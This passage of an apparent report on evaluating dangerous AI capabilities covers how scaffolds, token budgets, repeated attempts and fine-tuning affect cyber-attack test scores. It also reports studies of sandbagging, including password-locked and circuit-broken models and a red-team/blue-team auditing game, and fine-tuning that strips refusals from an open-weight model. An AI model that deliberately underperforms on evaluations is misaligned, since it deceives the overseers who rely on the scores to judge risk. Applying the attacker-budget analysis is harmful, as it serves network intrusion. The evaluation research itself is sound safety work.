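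Other studies report small effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7%, and the task 32%. Even a small share of the variance can reflect a sizable difference in success rate. If one scaffold solved 55% of the tasks and another 45%, the choice between them would explain 1% of the variance, because each scaffold's runs would still be split almost evenly between successes and failures. One of the three models scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but the amount of text a model processed per solved task differed by up to fortyfold, which matters to an attacker on a limited budget.

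Task length probably explains part of the disagreement. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment in which software automatically improved a coding scaffold. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, tools 3.3, and the code between model and tools 2.2, while the rewritten system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on its cyber ranges when the scaffold uses compaction, which preserves the relevant information as a run gets long. By contrast, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% both with and without Codex on a test of specialist biological knowledge, where each question needs only an answer. A scaffold seems to matter most on tasks where a model would otherwise lose track of what it was doing, such as breaking into a company network.

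A small test will not settle which scaffold is best. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks and found that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to four tasks, but rerunning one model with nothing changed moved its score by two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) advises testing each model in several scaffolds. It found that model rankings were nearly the same across scaffolds on some benchmarks and very different on others, with agreement ranging from 0.151 to 0.852 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scaffolds with similar totals can also solve different tasks. If two scaffolds each get the model into six practice networks, but only three of those networks are the same, a criminal using both can reach nine. Testers should compare that nine with the number reached in two runs of a single scaffold, since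 a second run usually reaches some new networks even when the scaffold stays the same.

OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, and advises them on getting the most from each model. This is a sensible minimum, but treating it as the maximum would be a poor choice given METR's results, and would let OpenAI decide how hard others test its models.

### When the scaffold changes the question

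A scaffold can also alter what a test measures. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with direct questions and in three scaffolds: ReAct, "map-reduce" (which splits a question into parts for separate workers and combines their answers), and a pair of agents in which one criticises the other. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

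ReAct and the critic each lowered measured safety by 0.8 points on average, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. This drop seems to come largely from the question format. Most questions were multiple choice, and when map-reduce split them up, it usually dropped the answer options before the workers saw them. In a separate experiment, Gringras changed the same questions from multiple choice to open-ended, which alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. The averages also combine opposite effects. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

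These benchmarks measure social bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and whether a model refuses the right requests, not whether it could break into a network or help make a weapon. A lower safety score does not mean a model is more able to do harm. The near-zero result for ReAct is particularly weak evidence about dangerous tasks. Its only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. Most of the questions needed only one answer, so there was little for a loop to improve. On a practice network, a model can do nothing without tools, so the same scaffold could determine whether it succeeds.

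The map-reduce result also applies here as a warning about test design. Suppose a scaffold for the practice networks gives each worker agent one part of the job but omits a detail found only in the original instructions. The workers will fail, and the score will look like a limit on the model. Testers can catch this by reading what each agent received. Gringras read responses alongside their scores and found a bug in the scoring code that had created a false gap of 48 points.

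### Overfitting

Whenever testers improve the set-up's score on the development set, they risk overfitting, which means fitting the set-up so closely to particular tasks that its score no longer reflects performance on others. The test score will be too high if testers tune on the test tasks themselves, but it may be too low if they overfit to the development set, because changes that helped on the development tasks can hurt performance on new ones.

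Answers can also reach the model through the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a report that one of the official scaffolds for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark it used, shows the model worked examples that overlap with the test set. A model in that scaffold may get credit for solving something it has just read. Most cases are less blatant. For example, testers might watch the model fail on the development networks and add a line to its prompt about where to look for the protected file. If the same team built all the networks and always put the file in a similar place, that line supplies part of the solution to every test task.

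METR offers a usable test for such hints, based on how widely they apply. Facts that apply to nearly any task, such as the date or how the tools work, belong in the prompt, and a failure caused by leaving them out is spurious. If a model fails because it lacks a hint that helps only on particular tasks, the failure is real and should count. General advice that any experienced intruder would know falls in between. It is fair to include when the evaluation represents the professional group, but not when it represents the lone intruder, who would not know to write it. Hints in the task itself raise a similar problem, which is part of scenario design.

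Several checks can reveal overfitting:

- Compare the two sets. A much higher score on the development set is suspicious, especially if the model also fails in different ways on the test set.
- Run a less tuned version of the scaffold on the test set. If it does better, the tuning has hurt.
- Put a weaker model, whose ability the testers already know, in the same scaffold. If it solves tasks that should be beyond it, the scaffold is probably solving part of them.
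- Remove suspect hints one at a time and rerun. A large drop shows how much of the score came from the hint.
- Look for memorised answers, such as long passages copied from a published solution or a high score from a run with poor reasoning. METR advises against discarding a task merely because the model did well on it.
- Build new tasks, ideally with people who have not seen the scaffold, and see whether the score holds.

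Outsiders can make some of these checks if they have the transcripts. NIST, the American standards agency, recommends sharing transcripts, or a representative sample of the tasks, while keeping a held-out test set private. It gives the example of SWE-bench, where other researchers used the public logs to work out how far a loophole in the code history had affected the leaderboard. Full transcripts of dangerous tasks could help attackers if published, so a developer may have to show them only to a few trusted reviewers.

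## Setting the budget of tokens, time and attempts

A scaffold helps only until the run reaches its limit, which testers may set in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), hours, money or number of attempts, mostly to keep the test affordable. For a long time the exact limit made little difference to cyber tests, because models lost track of their work and stopped making progress well before reaching it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that this changed with models released around November 2025. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. A model may now score low at an ordinary budget only because it ran out of tokens.

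### From one score to a curve

Suppose the testers run the model five times on each of the twenty practice networks, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and record when each success comes. They can then work out what they would have seen at any lower limit by ignoring the successes that came after it. The figures below are invented, with costs close to those that AISI reports.

| Tokens per run | Average cost per run | Successful runs out of 100 | Networks reached at least once |
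|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 million | $2 | 14 | 5 |
| 50 million | $9 | 24 | 8 |
| 100 million | $16 | 30 | 9 |

With the same model and scaffold, a team that stopped at 1 million tokens would report a success rate of 1%, and one that stopped at 100 million would report 30%. Evaluators can estimate the success rate at a smaller budget from a longer run by ignoring successes that came after the smaller limit. This works only if the model does not know its limit, since a model that knew it had few tokens left might hurry.

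Testers can also plot success against money, attempts or reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks about a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots many results as curves over reasoning effort instead of giving single scores. For two tests on software vulnerabilities, it plots success against output tokens. OpenAI ran one of these, ExploitGym, with both two-hour and six-hour limits, which helps readers tell whether time or tokens limited the model. More effort does not always help, as OpenAI found on a test of training small models, where its models at higher effort sometimes optimised too narrowly for the evaluation and did worse.

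OpenAI gives no such curve for the test most relevant to its Critical cyber threshold. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol spent days looking for ways to attack hardened, widely used software but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI calls the budget "high test-time-compute" but gives no figure. It says the model's main weakness was judging which leads to pursue, rather than the breadth of its search. That is some reason to think a larger budget would not have changed the result, but a curve would have been better evidence.

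### Many attempts at the same task

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success, which evaluators call pass@k, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 2% and k = 100, it is about 87%.

The formula holds for one task at a time. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan et al., 2025) applies it to each task and then averages the results. Averaging p first gives the wrong answer. Suppose half the practice networks have p = 4% and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 2%, but with 100 attempts at each network the model will get into only about 49% of them, because more attempts don't help on the networks where p = 0.

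| Practice networks, all with an average p of 2% | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every network at 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| Many near zero, a few much higher | 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| Half at 4%, half at zero | 2% | 17% | 49% | 50% |

(In the middle row, p follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49, so the average success rate after k attempts is k/(k + 49).) The three sets of networks look almost identical after ten attempts, but are up to 38 percentage points apart after 100. For a given average p, any variation in p between tasks lowers the average success rate after repeated attempts, because some of the extra attempts go to tasks that are already easy or nearly hopeless.

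Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. On each task, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a whole set, improvement was usually much slower, because a few tasks with tiny success rates stayed unsolved even after many attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers got past its safeguards on every harmful prompt within the attempts allowed, which left no hard cases to slow the overall rate.

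The average can also understate the danger. A criminal group that does not care which company it robs can give up on the networks it cannot break into and keep trying the rest, where at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 98% of the time. Testers should therefore report the success rate on each network, or at least how widely the rates vary.

### What larger budgets have bought

In the widest comparison, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task in each condition and limits of 5 to 100 million tokens. The scaffold used compaction to keep long runs going, and the model could try again after a wrong answer.

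The highest limit was for The Last Ones, a practice attack on a simulated company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Three of the five models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, a late version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at a high one. AISI had found that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. AISI reported that the late version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. OpenAI's system card gives AISI's result for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10, which suggests that a difference of one success means little.

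Fixed budgets understate capability most on long tasks. In cyber and software work, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would need, into the millions for an hour's work and the billions for a week's, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. At the current frontier, increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the estimated time horizon on AISI's shorter cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14, at 80% reliability. The trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

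The benefit of more tokens varies in other subjects. McFadyen and colleagues found that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, which scores medical conversations, an increase from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

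These curves cannot fall, because they count a success from the moment it appears, even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, in runs where the model got no feedback on whether it was right, results dropped on most benchmarks. This matters less for hacking, where success is easy to recognise.

Tokens cost different amounts for different models, so comparing models by money spent may be more useful to someone thinking about attackers. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran agents three times on each of 39 hacking challenges and on 31 questions from a public exercise in which defenders investigate attacks through security logs. They capped most runs at $2.10, then recalculated the scores as though the cap had been $0.80.

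| Model | Hacking challenges, $0.80 → $2.10 | Defensive exercise, $0.80 → $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that spending affects performance on attack and defence differently. The results for Opus and DeepSeek fit this conclusion. In separate runs, doubling DeepSeek's spending limit on the defensive exercise to $4.20 added only 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. But GPT-5.5 gained more from extra money on defence than on attack. A model may also need no budget to answer some of the defensive questions. With no tools and only the text of the questions, Opus earned half the points, perhaps because the exercise has been public since 2017.

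Attackers can also spend their budget on having a model learn from its failures. The Princeton-led study *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with eight hours on one high-end AI chip, costing under $36. The attacker used an open-weight model that solved 58% of 36 tasks from a high-school hacking competition on the first attempt. The most effective use of the budget, which raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, was to have the model read the record of each failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions before trying again. Part of the gain came from having more attempts, but the method also beat plain repetition. Better models and harder tasks are now available, so the exact gain is out of date, but the method still needs no expertise and very little money.

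### One long run or many short ones

A budget of 100 million tokens allows one long run or a hundred runs of 1 million. On The Last Ones, the hundred short runs would have achieved nothing, because every model needed at least 30 million tokens. If a single run of that length has no chance of success (p = 0), the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, is also zero, however large k is.

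McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, one long run solved 42% and ten runs sharing the same total budget solved 61%. On FrontierMath the difference was under 3 points, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models generally gained less from restarting. An attack on a network also takes many dependent steps, so testers would do well to make a few very long runs first, find the length at which successes begin, and spend the rest of the budget on repeated runs of at least that length.

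### Forecasting from a small sample

Making 1,000 long runs on every network is impractical. If testers have made ten runs and three succeeded, they can estimate pass@5 directly by calculating the chance that a random five of those ten would include a success, which is 92%. To estimate the success rate for more attempts than they have made, they have to extrapolate.

Kazdan and colleagues do this by estimating how p varies across tasks. They fit a beta distribution to the number of successes and failures on each task, then average 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over that distribution. They also give more of the runs to the hardest tasks, because an easy task is almost certain to be solved within 100 attempts whether its p is 25% or 75%. When checked against 10,000 samples per problem, their forecasts were more accurate than those from the usual method of extending a line fitted to the first few attempts.

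The method assumes independent attempts with a fixed success probability p, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from failure, as in the Princeton study. It also assumes that p is above zero on every task. If half the networks are impossible to enter, the forecast will keep climbing towards 100% as the number of attempts k grows, while the real figure levels off at 50%. A small sample cannot distinguish an impossible network from one that the model enters once in 1,000 attempts, because 20 attempts on such a network will all fail 98% of the time.

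A related problem arises when millions of people send a model different requests. If request i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few unusually effective requests can account for most of it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this probability for each request in a small sample, even when the model would nearly always refuse. They plotted the ten highest values against the logarithm of the number of requests, using a scale on which the points should form a straight line, and extended the line to larger numbers of requests.

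From 900 requests about dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the most effective of 90,000 requests was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. That is useful for noticing a problem early but too coarse to settle a close decision, since a true risk of 1% could produce a forecast of 0.1% or 10%. Across all their misuse settings, they underestimated the probability 34% of the time. They also assumed that real users send the same kinds of requests as the testers and do not adapt.

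### When to stop

The best reason to stop raising the budget is that the success curve has flattened. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and the length of runs until success stops rising, and publishing the evidence that it has. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than 1 percentage point at the rate of the last doubling. In the practice networks, the last doubling added 6 points, or about 20 points per tenfold increase (6 ÷ log₁₀ 2), so the curve was still rising steeply. This standard is hard to meet in a small test. With 100 runs, one extra success in the last doubling equals 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so the curve counts as flat only if the last doubling adds no successes.

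The test set-up can also make a curve look flat. In the cost-aware study, DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain nothing on the hacking challenges from a budget above $0.80, but its runs were capped at $0.75. On the defensive exercise, 14 of the 93 DeepSeek v4 Flash runs at the higher cap hit a separate limit on the number of messages. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 9.4% of the hacking challenges because it refused in 106 of 117 runs, which no budget would have changed. It solved 87.2% in later runs, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Wei and colleagues saw agents repeat one failed command until they ran out of turns. Testers should check why the unsuccessful runs ended before concluding that a larger budget doesn't help.

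If the score is still rising with budget when the money runs out, it is only a lower bound for that set-up and cannot show that the model is below a threshold. AISI's cyber results rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of tokens, so a developer can extrapolate a little beyond the budget it tested, though the pattern may not continue. The developer can also continue testing only on the unsolved networks, where further successes would change the assessment most.

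Testers can also stop once the budget exceeds what any relevant actor would spend. At AISI's average of about $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens, the lone intruder's €3,000 would pay for roughly 300 runs, and the criminal group's €1 million for about 100,000 if it had no other expenses. The 100 runs in the table above cost $1,600, so the developer cannot rule out criminals spending that much. Even a good estimate of what an actor would spend becomes outdated as prices fall.

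Irregular proposes tracking cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. AISI suggests finding the budget that minimizes this, to avoid paying for tokens that achieve little. That works for measuring efficiency, but it can stop a test of a dangerous ability too early. In the practice networks, cost per success is lowest at 10 million tokens, at about $14, and by then the model has reached five networks. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens costs another $1,400 and adds 16 successes, at about $88 each, and the model reaches four more networks. A criminal who expects thousands of dollars from each break-in would pay $88 for a success.

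### Attempts that alert a defender

Repeated attempts help most when a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. An attacker with a copy of a program can study it offline for as long as the money lasts, but failed logins on a company's network may lock an account or alert the security team. Wei and colleagues call targets that keep the effects of earlier attempts "stateful" and allow the attacker only one attempt at them, so the right measure for these targets is success on the first try.

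Many real targets fall between these extremes. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that each failure has probability d of permanently locking the attacker out. The chance of eventual success is then p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)). With p = 2% and d = 10%, it is about 17%, even with unlimited attempts. A long run also contains many small attempts, any of which might alert a defender, so a token curve measured on an unmonitored network may overstate what the same budget would achieve on a monitored one.

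On CVE-Bench, a benchmark of weaknesses in web applications, OpenAI reported single-attempt success, averaged over three runs. It did so partly because a model that needs few attempts may evade systems that detect bulk attacks. In biology, each failure can waste weeks of laboratory work. OpenAI set a 30% threshold for recognising which designed proteins would bind to a target, reasoning that one unreliable step can hold back a whole project. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% even with four attempts.

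A criminal group that gets only one attempt per company can still try many companies. If it tries 100 companies once each, with a 2% chance of success at each, it has about an 87% chance of getting into at least one, unless the first companies to notice warn the others. The many-attempt figure is therefore the better guide for a developer deciding whether to sell such a group access, while a company worried about its own network can learn more from the single-attempt score.

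## Fine-tuning to find ability the model does not show

A larger budget will not help if the model has an ability but does not show it on any run. Testers can instead fine-tune the model and test it again. This can recover abilities for which nobody has found the right prompt. But fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a training service, and the results are harder to interpret because a higher score may reflect something the model learned during fine-tuning.

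### Why training can work where prompts fail

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do well on them, and a prompt is reasonable only if it does not supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it cannot include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from the developer when a suitable prompt exists but the developer does not know it.

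Failing to find a prompt that draws out an ability is weak evidence that none exists, since testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts and may not know what keeps the model from showing the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to people who described themselves as uneducated. A tester who had not thought of that cause would have had no reason to write a prompt that avoided it.

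Testers can use fine-tuning without knowing why a model does not show an ability. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model correct answers, called demonstrations, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. If the model already has the skill but something suppresses it, the easiest way to fit the demonstrations may be to weaken the suppression. That can take very few examples, whereas teaching a new skill usually takes many.

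In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This method suits tasks where people can recognise success but cannot demonstrate it. But the model must succeed at least occasionally, or the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a round of 640 attempts has about a 6% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.9999⁶⁴⁰).

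### How a fine-tuning test works

The testers could train the model on the fifteen practice networks they built for development and keep the original twenty for the test.

1. Run the model on the test networks before any training. Here it reaches the protected file in six of the twenty.
2. Set aside three of the fifteen development networks and train on the other twelve, using either demonstrations by skilled people or a reward for reaching the file.
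3. Check progress on the three spare networks and stop when the score there stops rising. Beyond that point, the model is probably memorising the training networks.
4. Run the trained model on the twenty test networks, with the same scaffold and budget as before.
5. Give a control model the same training and the same test. The control should have similar ability, and the testers should have good reason to think it is not holding back.

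Suppose the model rises from six networks to eleven and the control from five to eight. The control's gain suggests that the model learned enough in training to add about three networks, so hidden ability might account for the other two it gained. With only twenty networks, a difference of two could easily be chance.

The importance of the control depends on which user the test represents. An attacker who has the weights can run the same training, so the relevant score is eleven, wherever the ability came from. If the model stays on the developer's servers and customers can only prompt it, eleven may overstate what they could get from it.

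Testers also have to decide how closely the training tasks should resemble the test tasks. In the essay for Redwood Research, Clymer points out that if the two are very similar, the model may learn the skill during training. Even GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could probably learn to behave badly whenever a certain year appears in its prompt, so its success after direct training would be little evidence of what it could do before. Using less similar tasks reduces this problem, but a model could then deliberately underperform on only the test tasks.

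### The argument that training removes underperformance

Developers who rely on fine-tuning to deal with sandbagging need a reason to believe that it works. Clymer builds the argument from three premises:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal punishes underperformance, so a model that holds back gets a lower reward or a worse match to the demonstrations.
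3. Where the signal punishes underperformance, training removes it, and the improvement carries over to the test.

If all three hold, the trained model's test score should be close to the best it would do in real use.

The simplest way to support the first premise is to assign tasks from one pool at random to the training and test sets. With enough tasks, any kind of task on which the model holds back will turn up in both sets. Dangerous-capability tests rarely have enough tasks. Clymer imagines ten, split evenly between training and testing, and a model that holds back only on the one about colluding with other AI systems. If that task is in the test set, the training never addresses the problem, and if it is in the training set, the test no longer measures collusion. To fix this, the testers would have to write several tasks about collusion.

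Fine-tuning on demonstrations may not reveal ability a model is hiding, because the model may be able to recognise text it did not write. It could then imitate the demonstrations faithfully during training and still hold back when writing its own answers. Clymer suggests mixing human passages irregularly into the model's own text, so that the model cannot predict which will come next.

The second premise fails when the people who supply the training signal are weaker than the model. A grader who cannot tell an excellent attempt from a mediocre one will reward both, and a demonstrator who is worse at the task than the model may teach it to do worse. Clymer thinks this might become a problem only with models far beyond human ability, because a person can spend a week preparing or judging something that a model produces in five minutes. But a model can be better than people at particular tasks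 much sooner, such as recognising an anonymous writer by style, and its best approach may be one that people would never use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants, and training them to work like the humans might have made them worse.

The argument for the third premise is that sandbagging depends on an extra piece of reasoning, roughly that this is a test and a poor result would look safer. Dropping that reasoning is a simple change, much like dropping refusals, which takes very few examples. Still, Clymer lists several ways training could fail to do this. Demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may be too few. If a model sandbags on one training task in 1,000, correcting that can raise its average success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training only weakly rewards the correction. Some abilities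 may also arise without direct training. For example, a model that learned over days might also be able to learn over a month, and the developer might have no practical way to train it to show that. Clymer also considers whether a model could deliberately interfere with its own training, but worries more about the more ordinary failures, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

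### Experiments on models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can use password-locked models to measure how well an elicitation method works, and METR also suggests using them to check a test procedure. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues made password-locked models by training models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model whenever the prompt lacked the password. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions.

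Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a page of code. The reference demonstrations left a large gap on only one task, explaining mistakes, probably because the researchers had used reinforcement learning to make the hidden ability better than the demonstrations.

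These experiments also partly tested Clymer's premises. Training on one kind of mathematics problem or one group of subjects usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password, but training on a kind of task the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the locked ones. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama's level but often left them far below their true level, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this last result weakened the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude.

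Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code if the locked model's weak answers were sometimes right. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model so bad at the subject that good solutions rarely came up.

A password is an artificial way to hide an ability. The researchers had recently trained the models to do well on the tasks they then locked, so the ability may have been easier to recover than one that had never come up in testing. Deeper locking also made recovery harder in a toy experiment with tiny models, where those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

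*The Elicitation Game*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, hid model abilities with a method that is harder to undo than password-locking. The method adapts circuit-breaking, a safety technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when certain content comes up. On multiple-choice questions, prompts recovered the hidden ability of both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models. Activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered what the circuit-broken model could do, so a developer who had tested only with multiple-choice questions could have wrongly concluded that prompts were enough. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning whenever testers have the access it requires.

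### Removing sandbagging and detecting it

The testers in these experiments knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the testers were not told. Researchers from the AI Security Institute, the safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests included general reasoning, coding, hard science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe.

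Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. The red team had trained both from Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a password or a particular kind of formatting. The other three performed as well as they could. To confuse the blue team, the red team gave some models odd habits, such as constantly using double negatives.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

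| Model | What it was | Blue team's belief that it was sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on the hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

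The blue team had to give a sandbagger at least 90% and a benign model at most 50%, which probably made the figures more extreme than the team's real beliefs. In the first phase it got only Oak right, and said Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. In the second phase it got Cedar and Maple right, but reversed its correct verdict on Oak. Yew shows how much expectations influenced the results. The blue team had been given Llama 3.1 8B as a harmless model for comparison, but found the same model suspicious when, as Yew, it seemed to have more parameters and still did no better.

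Training removed the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned each model repeatedly on a single correct answer from a stronger model, and this one demonstration restored Cedar's full performance on each task. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised that score by only 13 points, so most of the gain went beyond the ability the red team had hidden. Training had apparently also taught Oak something or improved it in some other way.

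Benign models also improved sometimes. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it, and the harmless comparison model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. The procedure also inflated gains a little by choosing the training stage that scored best on the test itself. On a 100-question test, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so picking the best of ten stages could add several points by luck.

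Two kinds of training that take less work failed in ways that support Clymer's concerns. When the researchers trained Cedar on one task, it usually improved on others. Oak hardly improved at all on the hacking challenges after training on other tasks, which persuaded the blue team that it was probably benign. The researchers also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. This did not improve either sandbagger's performance and often made it worse, so a helpful-only model can still be sandbagging. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities by training models not to refuse, but often with training examples much closer to the test.

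None of the other methods reliably separated the two groups. The blue team tried sixteen unusual system prompts, including Bible verses, and found that some irrelevant prompts improved benign models' performance. Deception probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, flagged Cedar, but the double negatives also triggered them. After the game, Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the weights, which can disrupt whatever suppresses an ability. On average, the best score under noise was 9% above normal on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% above normal on the others. This difference was too small to identify individual cases.

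For now, Taylor and colleagues advise developers to train every model on the tasks in the test, whether or not they suspect it of sandbagging. This also addresses accidental underperformance, so developers don't need to distinguish it from sandbagging. However, the red team had trained its models to underperform without reasoning about doing so. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might be easier to catch or harder to retrain.

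### Fine-tuning a model as an attacker would

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can use fine-tuning to make it more dangerous, whether or not it was hiding any abilities. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

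The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges from school, university and unclassified competitions, and used a separate set to decide when to stop training. They kept the professional-level challenges and five cyber ranges for the final test.

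They compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and trailed it on the others. On four further tests run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

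Most of the biology gains came from ending refusals and from browsing. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned one beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had created extra training data for that skill.

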